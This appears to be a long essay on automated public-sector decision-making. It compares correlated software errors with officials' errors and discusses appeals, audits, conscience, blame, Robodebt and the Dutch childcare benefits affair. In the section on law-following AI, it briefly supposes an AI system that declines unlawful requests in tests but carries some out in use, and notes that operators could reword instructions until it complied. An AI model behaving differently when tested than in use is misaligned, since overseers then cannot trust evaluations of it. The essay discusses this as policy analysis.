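Suppose 10,000 people make valid claims, 5 per cent are wrongly refused, and anyone refused can apply twice more. The first decision wrongly refuses 500 people. If officials decide the claims and err independently, a second official wrongly refuses 25 of those 500, and a third wrongly refuses about one of the 25 (10,000 × 0.05³ = 1.25). If a program always fails the same 5 per cent, it refuses all 500 people three times. The officials and the program would get the same score on a test of accuracy that covered only first applications.

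The comparison is closer if all 10,000 people must make a new claim each year for three years. Each system then produces 1,500 wrong refusals. The officials' errors fall on about 1,430 people, nearly all of whom lose one year's benefit, while the program wrongly refuses the same 500 people every year. The program's errors seem worse, because a family may be able to borrow enough to get through one bad year but not three. But the officials wrongly refuse almost three times as many people, so the answer isn't obvious to someone who thinks that any wrongful refusal is serious.

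The example also assumes that the agency can pay everyone who qualifies. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a shared algorithm can't leave more people jobless if the number of jobs is fixed. A candidate whom one firm narrowly rejects is next in line at another, because that firm's first choice has already taken a job. Similarly, if a council has 100 flats for 150 eligible families, 50 families will go without a flat, and the method of choosing affects only which 50. But Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people when everyone above a fixed threshold succeeds. Most benefits work that way, so their reply is much weaker for the tenant than for job applicants.

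Sharing an algorithm can do a different kind of damage when employers or landlords use it to choose applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that employers who all adopt one algorithm can end up with worse staff overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own method. Several independent judgments can together contain more information about the candidates than one good judgment.

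### How often separate systems share errors

The program in the example is an extreme case because it fails the same people every time. Researchers have also studied how much the mistakes of separate systems overlap. Most of their evidence comes from outside government, so it is a better guide to how software behaves than to how many benefit claimants it harms.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the tone of a text. On one set of speech recordings, the systems of Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on about 22, 26 and 47 per cent of the examples. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed together on about 2.7 per cent, but they did so on 12.9 per cent. In all eleven data sets they studied, the researchers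 found more shared failures than independent errors would produce.

Better software did surprisingly little for the people whom every system failed. When one company improved its system, examples that its two rivals had also got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have fixed, but on average only 10 per cent of those it did fix.

Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This may be partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. An agency that replaced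 its model with a better one from another supplier might therefore keep many of the old mistakes. However, the study included no models newer than early 2025, and results from exam questions may not carry over to benefit claims.

Shared training data is one likely cause. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that it reliably made systems' outcomes more alike, but found mixed results for systems adapted from the same general-purpose model.

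Bommasani and colleagues studied real decisions, using records of about 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each job compared their play with that of existing staff. On average the models rejected 42 per cent of applications, meaning that they did not recommend the applicant and the employer was unlikely to look further.

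At that average rate, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected for all four if the decisions were independent. The actual figure was 10 per cent, and 4 per cent of those who applied for ten jobs were rejected for all ten. The 3 per cent estimate is rough because some jobs are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this and still found significantly more repeated rejection than independence predicts. One cause is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant in several applications.

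These figures don't show that the models were wrong, because nobody measured how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. When the researchers had the company run 939 applicants through 495 models, each applicant passed at least 52. But the researchers estimated that applicants would have to apply for 25 jobs to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

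### Whether officials err independently

Bommasani and colleagues contrast pymetrics with an experiment in which economists sent some 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The same invented applicant failed everywhere about as often as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. This is weaker evidence of independent human judgment than it seems, because the economists had made the applications about equally attractive, so the companies had few real differences to agree on, and some of the companies probably used software themselves.

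Other evidence suggests that people share many errors. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two diagnostic models on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies to determine the correct diagnoses. The doctors were both right or both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and this clustering was stronger for them than for the models. The models' results clustered most for patients with dark skin, a pattern the doctors didn't show. Two doctors are a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that human errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan also cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. An applicant with an accent may therefore face the same prejudice at many firms.

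Officials in one agency probably share some of their errors, because they have more in common than managers at different firms. They attend the same training, follow the same manual, work towards the same targets and read the same payroll records. The Social Security Administration found that courts kept returning its judges' decisions for much the same reasons, and Dutch officials gave women students smaller grants because of a shared custom. But asylum judges in one building disagreed so widely that many of the people they refused would have had a good chance of asylum with a colleague.

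Even a small share of common errors changes the result of the 10,000-claim example. Suppose the manual tells staff to count all back pay as ordinary income, every official follows it, and this instruction causes a tenth of the wrong refusals. Those 50 people are refused every time, whoever reads their files, and independent errors add about one more person. The table shows how the numbers change as one mistaken rule causes more of the errors. The arithmetic is the same whether the rule is in a manual or a program.

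| Share of the 500 errors caused by one rule | People refused three times | People who get relief if 2 per cent appeal | People who get relief if the agency corrects the rule and reruns every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 1 | 10 | 0 |
| A tenth | About 51 | 10 | 50 |
| Half | About 250 | 10 | 250 |
| All | 500 | 10 | 500 |

Software doesn't always belong in the bottom row. A language model may give different answers when an agency runs the same file through it twice, and in that case some of the people refused would succeed on a second attempt.

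### What appeals and audits can correct

The third column shows what happens if 2 per cent of the 500 appeal, all ten win, and the tribunal corrects only those ten cases. Under either system, ten people then get their money and 490 don't.

If officials err independently, most of the 490 can fix the error by reapplying. But if a program applies a mistaken rule, reapplying does not help, and even the ten winners may lose when they next renew their claims. The lack of review therefore does more harm when one rule causes the errors, because people cannot make up for it by reapplying.

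But a single mistaken rule also makes systemic review more productive. An auditor who checks 60 of the valid claims at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong refusal, whether officials or software made it. If the error is one official's slip, correcting it helps one tenant but doesn't help the auditor find the others. To find them, the agency would have to reread every refusal, including those it was right to make. If the error comes from the rule on back pay, the agency can correct the rule and rerun every case, and all 500 people get their money. If a tribunal needs a day for each appeal, it helps one person a day. An auditor could spend 500 days looking for the faulty rule and still help people at the same rate.

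The ten appeals could lead to the same discovery, since all ten tenants would complain about back pay. But someone with the power to change the rule has to read them together. Engstrom calls it well known that individual challenges to benefit decisions do little to fix systemic problems. American courts can't easily fix those problems themselves, because *Norton* prevents them from ordering a general overhaul of a government programme.

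Software has a practical advantage once somebody finds the fault. If the agency has kept the claimants' data, it can rerun 10,000 cases through a corrected program overnight, while officials with a corrected manual would have to go through the files again. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome depends on one algorithm rather than many. Under either system, correcting the decision doesn't help a family who have already lost their home until someone compensates them.

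A correction can also spread new mistakes. When Amazon updated its software for judging the tone of texts, the new version fixed 78 examples in one data set that every system had got wrong, but failed on 78 others that every system then got wrong. An agency should therefore rerun the cases it used to get right as well as those it got wrong.

The errors of a complex statistical model may not come from any rule that an auditor can name. An agency that finds no particular fault to fix could replace the model with another that also wrongly refuses 5 per cent of valid claims. If the two models' errors were independent, the new one would pay 475 of the original 500 people but refuse 475 whom the old one had paid. The number of wrongful refusals would stay the same, though most would fall on different people.

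Systemic review can also miss a problem if it relies on overall averages. American guidelines treat a hiring process as suspect if one racial group's success rate is significantly below four-fifths of the most successful group's. The pymetrics models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants across all jobs, well within the limit. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, about one job in ten failed the test for Black applicants. An auditor who checks only a benefit program's overall error rate could similarly miss the errors affecting claimants with back pay.

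### A difference in degree

Scale is a difference in degree under the working test, because officials can repeat errors too. Two hundred clerks with a mistaken manual would refuse largely the same people as a program with a mistaken rule. In both cases, the remedy would be to find the rule, correct it and decide the affected claims again. Mashaw wanted random checks partly to catch officials' repeated mistakes. An agency can also make its software less uniform, for example by sending some refusals to a caseworker or a second program.

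One reply is that no office follows its manual perfectly. Suppose the clerks overlook the mistaken instruction once in twenty cases and get those cases right by accident. About 430 of the 500 people would still lose three times, compared with all 500 under the program. The extra 70 people matter, but either way an auditor would look for the same error and the agency would correct it the same way.

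Speed is a stronger reason to treat software differently. Clerks might need months to decide 10,000 claims, and a supervisor or tribunal could notice the mistake after the first few hundred. A program can send out all 500 wrong refusals overnight, before anyone can appeal. This makes it more important to test a program on sample claims before using it. Testing a new manual is also sensible, but less urgent, because an agency can withdraw the manual while most claims are still undecided.

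## Conscience, mercy and responsibility

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes her story from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil.

The strongest argument that automated decisions differ in kind from those of officials is that officials have a conscience. An official whom nobody reviews can still hesitate over a harsh result, make an exception, refuse an instruction, resign or tell a newspaper. If no tribunal ever sees a tenant's claim, the caseworker's conscience still gives her some protection. A program has no conscience, so she has no protection if it refuses her claim and nobody reviews the refusal.

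The argument contains three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that only people can do justice to an individual case, that only people can refuse to take part in a wrong, and that only people can take the blame for one.

### Judging a case on its own merits

Those who want people involved in automated decisions often assume that an agency should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide it. Neither a rule written before the tenant applied nor a score based on other people's claims meets that standard.

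Much of the writing on this objection concerns criminal justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms rely on facts about populations, while the law is committed to evaluating the individual carefully. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, points out that parental neglect or experience of domestic violence can raise an offender's risk score, so the state may treat people as predestined to commit crimes. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, holds that punishing people based on a prediction infringes their right to be treated as individuals, even if the prediction is fair and accurate.

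These objections are weaker outside punishment, since a housing agency doesn't have to decide whether a tenant deserves blame. Huq adds that good human judgment also depends on generalisations, and that developers can design a program to consider individual information too.

Huq does accept one difference between kinds of evidence. Suppose a laptop displays a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can sensibly bet that the screen is blue. A friend who sees the blue screen has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen another colour if the screen had been showing one. Huq thinks this difference matters when the state establishes past facts to assign responsibility, but much less for predictions, which are governments' main use of machine learning.

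The tenant's claim depends partly on a past fact, namely whether the money that took her over the limit was six months' arrears. A 70 per cent score based on similar claims is like the owner's bet, and the employer's letter is like the friend's glance. She could fairly complain if the agency acted on the score and ignored the letter. But an agency could give the letter to a language model, and a caseworker could leave it unread because she thinks most such claims are bogus. The complaint is about which evidence the agency used, so it applies equally to software and officials.

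### Mercy, prejudice and empathy

Individual justice may also mean seeing that a rule works badly for a particular person. *Street-Level Algorithms* gives everyday examples of this flexibility, such as a police officer who lets a driver go for being slightly over the speed limit and a teacher who relaxes a course's prerequisites. In *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024), a UK Supreme Court judge, wants people to stay involved in applying sweeping policies so that they can act as "safety-valves" in individual cases. He thinks this may be particularly important in welfare and social housing, on which many people's livelihoods depend.

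An official may lawfully be lenient only where the law gives her a choice, as it gives Covilla's health authority. If a caseworker decides that the back pay is ordinary income but pays the tenant anyway out of pity, she breaks the law, just as she would if she refused a valid claim out of dislike.

The freedom to be kind also leaves room for prejudice, as the Dutch officials showed when they gave women students smaller grants. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that federal judges no longer had to follow official sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Huq doubts that the differences grew because judges were fitting sentences more closely to offenders. Binns, who defends individual justice, warns that applying human judgment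 to only some automated cases can create new inequities. For example, an agency that sent only well-written complaints to a caseworker would favour educated claimants.

People may want more from an official than the right outcome. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, thinks that automated government could satisfy most existing principles of administrative law and still lack empathy. He wants people to keep the chance to talk to a human being, explain their side and have somebody acknowledge their difficulties, but he cautions against overstating how much empathy bureaucracies show now. He suggests that software could decide claims while the staff it relieves of paperwork spend more time with claimants. If courts create a new right, he would prefer a right to human empathy to a right to a human decision.

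Sales also thinks being heard by another person has value apart from any effect on the decision. Huq replies that appearing before an official can be humiliating. A stranger with power over the claimant goes through her failings, perhaps hurriedly, and may dislike her. Some people find an impersonal system easier to deal with, and Huq mentions users of an automated therapist who say they "don't feel judged". Both are probably right about some claimants, which is a reason to let people choose whether to speak to a person.

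But sympathy alone won't help the tenant pay the rent, so at least some of the people who listen need authority to change the result or to send the case to somebody who can.

Agencies can keep officials for cases that need individual handling, as German tax and benefit law already does. Recognising those cases is harder. A program can pick out files with features its designers listed, but it would miss circumstances that nobody foresaw, which a caseworker might notice while checking something else in the file. The tenant knows what is unusual about her income, so she should be able to reach an official whether or not the software has flagged her file. Claimants would need the same route if two hundred clerks applied a checklist they had no power to depart from. Individual justice is therefore a good reason to provide for exceptions, but it doesn't make automated decisions different in kind.

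### Officials who refuse

Routing exceptions to people doesn't help when the agency itself is doing wrong. An agency that wants to refuse valid claims will not design a way to correct those refusals, so claimants depend on staff who won't cooperate with the agency.

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) explains why front-line staff can resist. Superiors can't watch every encounter with the public, so what the staff do becomes, in effect, the policy. But Lipsky found that staff use much of this freedom just to cope with their workload. They ration their attention, develop routines and sometimes concentrate on the clients most likely to succeed.

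Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist, worked as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency for his book *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He describes the staff as moral agents who have to balance competing demands, such as efficiency and care for the person in front of them. Daily pressure pushes many of them towards a narrower view of the job. Some become indifferent and process people as files, some become enforcers who look for cheats, and some become so devoted to certain clients that they neglect the rest. An official who starts the job with a conscience may therefore seldom act on it a few years later.

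Officials also resist automated tools for reasons that have little to do with the public. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes research by Sarah Brayne, who observed Los Angeles police officers using software that predicts crime, and by Angèle Christin, who observed prosecutors and judges using a risk assessment tool. Both groups felt that managers could use the technology to monitor their work and limit their discretion, and they resisted it. Such resistance may protect a defendant from a bad score or a bad judge from scrutiny.

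Even sincere refusals don't always help the people they affect. In 1938 and 1939 Paul Grüninger, a Swiss police commander, let Jewish refugees into the country after the government had closed the border, and he falsified papers to conceal it. He lost his job and was convicted, and a court cleared him only in 1995, more than twenty years after his death. Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, also acted on her conscience in 2015, when she refused to issue marriage licences because she objected to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court had just held that same-sex couples had a right to marry.

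The better argument for human refusal is that a large staff can be a check on government even when most of its members are timid or indifferent. Suppose a minister secretly orders the housing agency to refuse valid claims. If two hundred caseworkers must carry out the order and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will do so is about 87 per cent. If the minister needs only five people to change the software that decides claims, the chance is about 5 per cent. These figures are invented, and fear or loyalty could keep all two hundred caseworkers silent.

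Programmers have consciences too, and one who leaked the code could reveal the whole policy, whereas a caseworker might know only about her own files. But a programmer who never sees a claimant may not realise how a seemingly technical change affects people, and a contractor's staff may not know the law.

This comes closest so far to a difference in kind. Automation lets a handful of people carry out a policy that once needed the cooperation of hundreds. An agency can't get the same effect by reorganising its officials, because five people can't decide thousands of claims by hand in a few days. It is less clear that this difference calls for a new safeguard. An outside auditor who can inspect the program and its results would partly replace the lost check, and legal protection for whistleblowers could cover programmers and contractors. Officials' decisions already need both safeguards, but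 an agency that automates has less to fall back on without them.

### Whether software could decline unlawful orders

Fixed-rule software offers no resistance to such a minister. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's claim that machines in working order are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". A benefits program does follow its rules without exception, but the rules somebody put into it may be unlawful.

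Newer systems could be different. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for. By AI agents, they mean systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical examination of the proposal, explains that the proposal builds on the existing law of agency. Under that law, a person who acts for someone else still has her own duty to obey the law, so her employer can't escape the law by acting through her. On a Lawfare podcast, Cullen O'Keefe used the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law out of perfect loyalty.

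The proposal matters most for government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before officials entrust agents with public power, someone must verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. If this worked, the minister's unlawful order would fail however few people were involved. It might fail more reliably than it would with caseworkers, because every copy of the system would refuse it, whereas some caseworkers might comply for fear of losing their jobs.

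A system might decline unlawful requests in tests but carry out some of them in use. The government could also ask for a version without the restriction, or change the instructions until the system complied. A minister can dismiss a caseworker who refuses, but the replacement also has a conscience. A system's refusals would therefore be a much stronger safeguard if someone outside the agency controlled the system's training and checked which version the agency was running.

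The law may also be a poor guide for such systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that legislators wrote existing laws for people and organisations. Some actions are harmless when a person does them but harmful when software does them at high speed or on a large scale, and legal concepts such as intent are hard to apply to software. The tenant's refusal shows a more ordinary problem, in which the system misapplied a word whose meaning was uncertain. Nobody had ordered it to break the law, so a system that declined only orders it classified as illegal would still have issued the refusal.

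Software that obeyed the law perfectly would still not have a conscience. Grüninger broke the law then in force, and a law-following border system would presumably have turned the refugees away. A law-following licensing system would have issued the licences that Davis withheld. Such software would protect people well against officials who exceed their powers, but not against a cruel statute. It also has no obvious equivalent to resigning or telling a newspaper, and few agencies would buy software that could send claimants' files to a journalist.

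Law-following software also raises the question of who could overrule it. If no official can, a claimant whose lawful payment it wrongly treats as illegal faces another unreviewed decision, but if any official can, so can the minister. A court or another independent body could decide instead, as it might when an official disputes an order. The proposal's supporters don't claim to have settled such matters. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article "only a first step", and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology as "plausibly desirable". Law-following AI shows that some software could refuse an order, but an agency can't yet rely on it in place of staff who might object.

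### Who takes the blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn create a new problem in assigning blame. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can control it or at least predict what it will do. If a machine changes its behaviour through experience, its maker may not be able to predict the result, and its operator may not be able to prevent it. It then seems unfair to blame either of them and pointless to blame the machine.

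Large offices had a similar problem long before automation. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for it. In the housing agency, a lawyer might have drafted the manual's passage on back pay, a trainer simplified it, a manager set a target that left ten minutes for each file, and the caseworker followed her training. Each would have acted fairly reasonably, but together they wrongly refused the tenant.

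Thompson held that individual officials are responsible for what they contributed unless they have a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion, and that ignorance is no excuse if they should have known better. He rejected both always blaming the person at the top and blaming the whole organisation equally. His view answers much of Matthias's argument. The head of benefits can predict that a statistical model will make mistakes, even if he can't predict how it will treat each claim. If he introduces it without testing it or giving claimants a way to object, he is to blame for that choice.

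The law can also assign responsibility without finding an individual at fault. Sales suggests that courts could treat software's output as the act of the authority that chose to use it, much as some public bodies stay liable when a contractor carries out their duties negligently. An American court has already treated ChatGPT's output as the government's own. The tenant can then get a remedy from the agency even if nobody there understood the program. But this doesn't identify anyone who deserves blame, and a fine paid out of public funds may not worry the people who made the mistake.

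Automation makes the problem of many hands worse in some respects. It removes the official who judged the tenant's case and was at least an obvious person to question. It often adds a supplier's staff, who don't answer to the legislature. Some of the people involved may have left by the time the error appears, and everyone who remains can say that the computer decided. Having an official approve the results at the end may only give the agency somebody to blame, since people who supervise software often fail to catch its errors.

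But Sales points out that developers can program an automated system to keep a good audit trail. If the agency records who proposed the rule on back pay and who approved it, an investigator could trace the mistake more easily than in an office where staff passed the rule on by word of mouth. Some policy proposals would also require a named official to be accountable for every decision, automated or not. An official who answers for a million decisions can't have judged each one, so it is more realistic to hold her responsible for knowing how often the program is wrong and acting on it. The same duty would suit whoever writes a staff manual. The difference is one of degree, though a large one if the agency depends on a supplier that won't disclose its records.

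### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to serious decisions that are fully automated. Huq asks what could justify such a right. Since people choose the data and design the software, he thinks the right has meaning only if it requires human judgment after the software has classified the person. His main objection to the right is that adding this judgment may lead to wrong decisions for more people.

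He argues that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors than people at tasks that suit both. He cites studies in which probation officers overrode risk scores and made the predictions less accurate overall. Reserving human decisions for people who lose doesn't solve the problem, because some undeserving claimants will persuade an official, and who appeals may depend more on wealth or education than on the strength of the claim. If the rule is fixed, a claimant may also have nothing to add. If the training data omit something important, he would rather improve the data for everybody than correct one case at a time.

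He also does not think that mercy can support a right, because nobody is entitled to it. He acknowledges that human involvement can have wider benefits. It slows the use of state power, which might be valuable where drones could otherwise kill without a person's involvement, and it leaves room for someone to question lawmakers' decisions. But he thinks other institutions can provide these benefits, and that relying on individuals to complain is too haphazard. He proposes considering a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. He also accepts audits, and would not use machines for decisions with an ethical element or where there is too little data.

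Much of this is a convincing argument against having an official decide every claim, but it is less convincing against letting the tenant reach a person with the power to correct a refusal. A probation officer who overrides a risk score makes another guess about the future, while an official who reads the employer's letter may have evidence that the program lacked. "Exceptional" is not a fixed numerical rule, so new facts can matter. Even under a fixed rule, the records can be wrong, as Catherine Taylor's were.

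Huq replies that an error in one person's case is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, and that we should ask whether the system was flawed. He compares this to criminal trials, which tolerate some wrongful convictions. But the law also lets convicted people appeal, and someone who qualifies for housing benefit is legally owed it, however accurate the program is on average. Improving the data later would not give the tenant the money she needs for rent now. Her strongest claim is therefore to have the decision corrected. She would have the same claim if a caseworker had refused her, and it doesn't depend on showing that people generally decide better than machines.

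His point about other institutions also assumes that those institutions exist and function. Where courts can't review a decision and no auditor checks the program, the possibility that an official will object may be the only check left. People are then kept involved to restrain the agency, and a duty on the agency serves that purpose better than a right that each claimant must invoke. The agency would have to keep some staff who see real cases, have authority to stop the program and can report it to someone outside the agency. This duty would also protect claimants who never complain, including those who lack the education or money that Huq expects will determine who appeals.

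## Whether oversight fails because of machines or institutions

Some of the best-known failures of automated government went on for years before anyone stopped them. Weak oversight may explain these failures better than the software that critics often blame, because courts and auditors had seldom looked closely at many of these agencies' decisions before they were automated. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If weak institutions caused the harm, an agency that replaced its software with clerks could do the same harm again.

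### Two explanations

Engstrom defends the institutional explanation. Better data and methods have let governments automate tasks that matter more to people, such as choosing whom to investigate and deciding who gets a benefit. This has moved automation into legal grey holes, where the law already imposed few constraints, either because individual appeals seldom fix systemic errors or because courts chose not to review the decisions, as in *Heckler v. Chaney*. On this view, much of the secrecy around automated government results from legal choices rather than technical limits.

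Engstrom cites Alicia Solow-Niederman's *Algorithmic Grey Holes* (2023) for the idea. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus had earlier used "grey hole" for emergency laws whose legal limits on a government are so weak that it can do much as it pleases. He thought such weak limits were worse than none, because they make the government's conduct look lawful.

The kind of software involved also fits the institutional explanation, since much of the harm has come from crude tools in agencies without the money or staff to run them well. Engstrom mentions the program that cut disability benefits in Arkansas and Michigan's MiDAS, which wrongly flagged thousands of unemployed people for fraud. Those people had only a few days to respond. A short deadline is an agency's choice, and it would have been just as unfair if a clerk had made the accusation.

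Under the rival explanation, oversight was weak, but weak oversight used to do limited damage because each wrongful action took staff time. An agency that needs an hour of staff time for each accusation can't accuse 400,000 people in a few years without hiring a large number of investigators. Software removes that limit. It may also give a decision undeserved authority if people trust a calculated figure or a fluent explanation more than a colleague's hunch. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer who writes on federal regulation, insists in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026) that a language model is only a tool, and warns that agencies may treat it as a source of authority and expertise in its own right.

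Both explanations could be partly right. Four cases, three with software and one without, help to separate them. The relevant questions in each are which checks existed, why they failed, and whether officials could have done the same thing by hand with the staff and time a government might plausibly have. All four cases are known only because somebody eventually challenged the government, so they can't show how often oversight fails.

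### Robodebt and the tribunal rulings

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. In 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only what an employer had paid over a year or a period of employment. The program simply spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported.

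Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$13,000 in all. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other half, and correctly reports no income. Her pay averages A$500 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. The program therefore counts A$500 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefit, and bills her for money she was entitled to. The housing agency made the opposite mistake with the tenant by treating six months' pay as one month's.

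People could prevent the averaging by producing payslips, but some of the jobs had ended years earlier. If people didn't respond or couldn't find the records, the program used the average. This left recipients to disprove debts that the law required the government to establish. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

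Several people and institutions could have stopped the scheme. The royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal to cabinet the next year did not mention the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended improvements, but did not find the debts unlawful. According to the commission, officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal position.

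The tribunal that heard welfare appeals did identify the error. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which publishes its decisions, but it neither appealed nor applied the rulings to anyone else. First-tier decisions set no binding precedent and were unpublished, so other recipients could hardly learn that people with the same kind of debt had won.

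The department exploited the weakness of case-by-case review that Engstrom describes. An agency that quietly accepts every defeat can keep using a rule that it probably could not defend in open court. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was invalid until a second case that year, brought by Deanna Amato. None of this depended on a computer, since officials could have withheld the same legal advice and ignored the same rulings if clerks had done the averaging.

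Staff had used averages in some cases before Robodebt, and in the scheme's first year they still handled the cases themselves. But before the scheme they usually looked for better evidence, for example by asking the employer for payroll records, and the department examined only about 20,000 of the mismatches between tax and benefit records each year. By late 2016 the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

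At the earlier pace, staff would have examined fewer than 100,000 cases while the scheme ran, and would have avoided many of the false debts by contacting employers. The rival explanation is therefore right about the size of the harm. Clerks could have worked much faster if the department had told them to stop contacting employers and divide annual income by 26, but it would still have needed many more clerks to match the program. The scheme survived for four years because institutions were weak, but it reached so many people in that time largely because it was automated.

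### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Engstrom writes that in the Dutch affair an automated system wrongly accused 20,000 families of benefit fraud and reportedly brought down a government. The official count of affected parents later rose well above that figure. But he overstates the software's role, and the details of the affair support his general argument better than his summary does.

Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in advance, must pay part of the cost themselves, and must later be able to show what they paid. For years the tax authority read the legislation as all or nothing. If a mother received €10,000 but could prove she had paid only €1,200 of her €1,500 share, the authority would reclaim the whole €10,000 rather than an amount proportional to the missing €300. Parents who made small mistakes could owe tens of thousands of euros, and they usually couldn't pay in instalments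 if officials labelled the mistake deliberate or grossly negligent.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk, and that staff did not learn why a file had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority had found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

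The model did not decide that anyone had committed fraud, or how much a parent should repay. Officials also found many of their targets without it. In 2014 an anti-fraud team investigating a childminding agency in Eindhoven stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used it, without first establishing that each had done something wrong. Officials themselves also used nationality to search for suspected organised fraud.

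The courts could have softened the all-or-nothing rule. Parents' appeals reached the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, but for years it upheld the authority's strict reading. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could reduce the sum in proportion to the mistake. Parliament had not amended the relevant wording, so the more lenient reading had been available all along. The Council later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

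Other warnings had no more effect than the appeals. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation later that year, but parents still had to wait. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, civil servants, the administrative courts and parliament itself. The government resigned the following month.

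In this case, most of the harm would have occurred even if officials had done the work by hand. Without the model, the authority would have checked different families, and perhaps fewer foreign nationals, but it would still have ruined those whose paperwork was incomplete. A perfectly fair model would have spread the same excessive penalties more evenly.

The model may still have led officials to take suspicions more seriously than was justified. An official who opened a file marked high risk, without being able to see why, could easily read an innocent gap in the records as evidence of fraud. Amnesty's account makes this plausible but doesn't measure the effect. A tip from a senior colleague who refused to explain himself might have had the same effect. The model differed from such a colleague mainly in how many files it could flag, and in applying the same bias against foreigners to all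 of them.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Robodebt and the Dutch model used methods that people could have explained. In 2025, American officials used a language model in a way they themselves did not understand. A federal court in New York decided the case on 7 May 2026, and it is the best documented of the four.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, archives, museums and public education. Expert panels and staff review applications first, and Congress requires the agency's chair to hear the advice of a council of private citizens before awarding most grants. The agency almost never cancelled a grant. An official who had worked there for roughly two decades could recall only a couple of cancellations, in which the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

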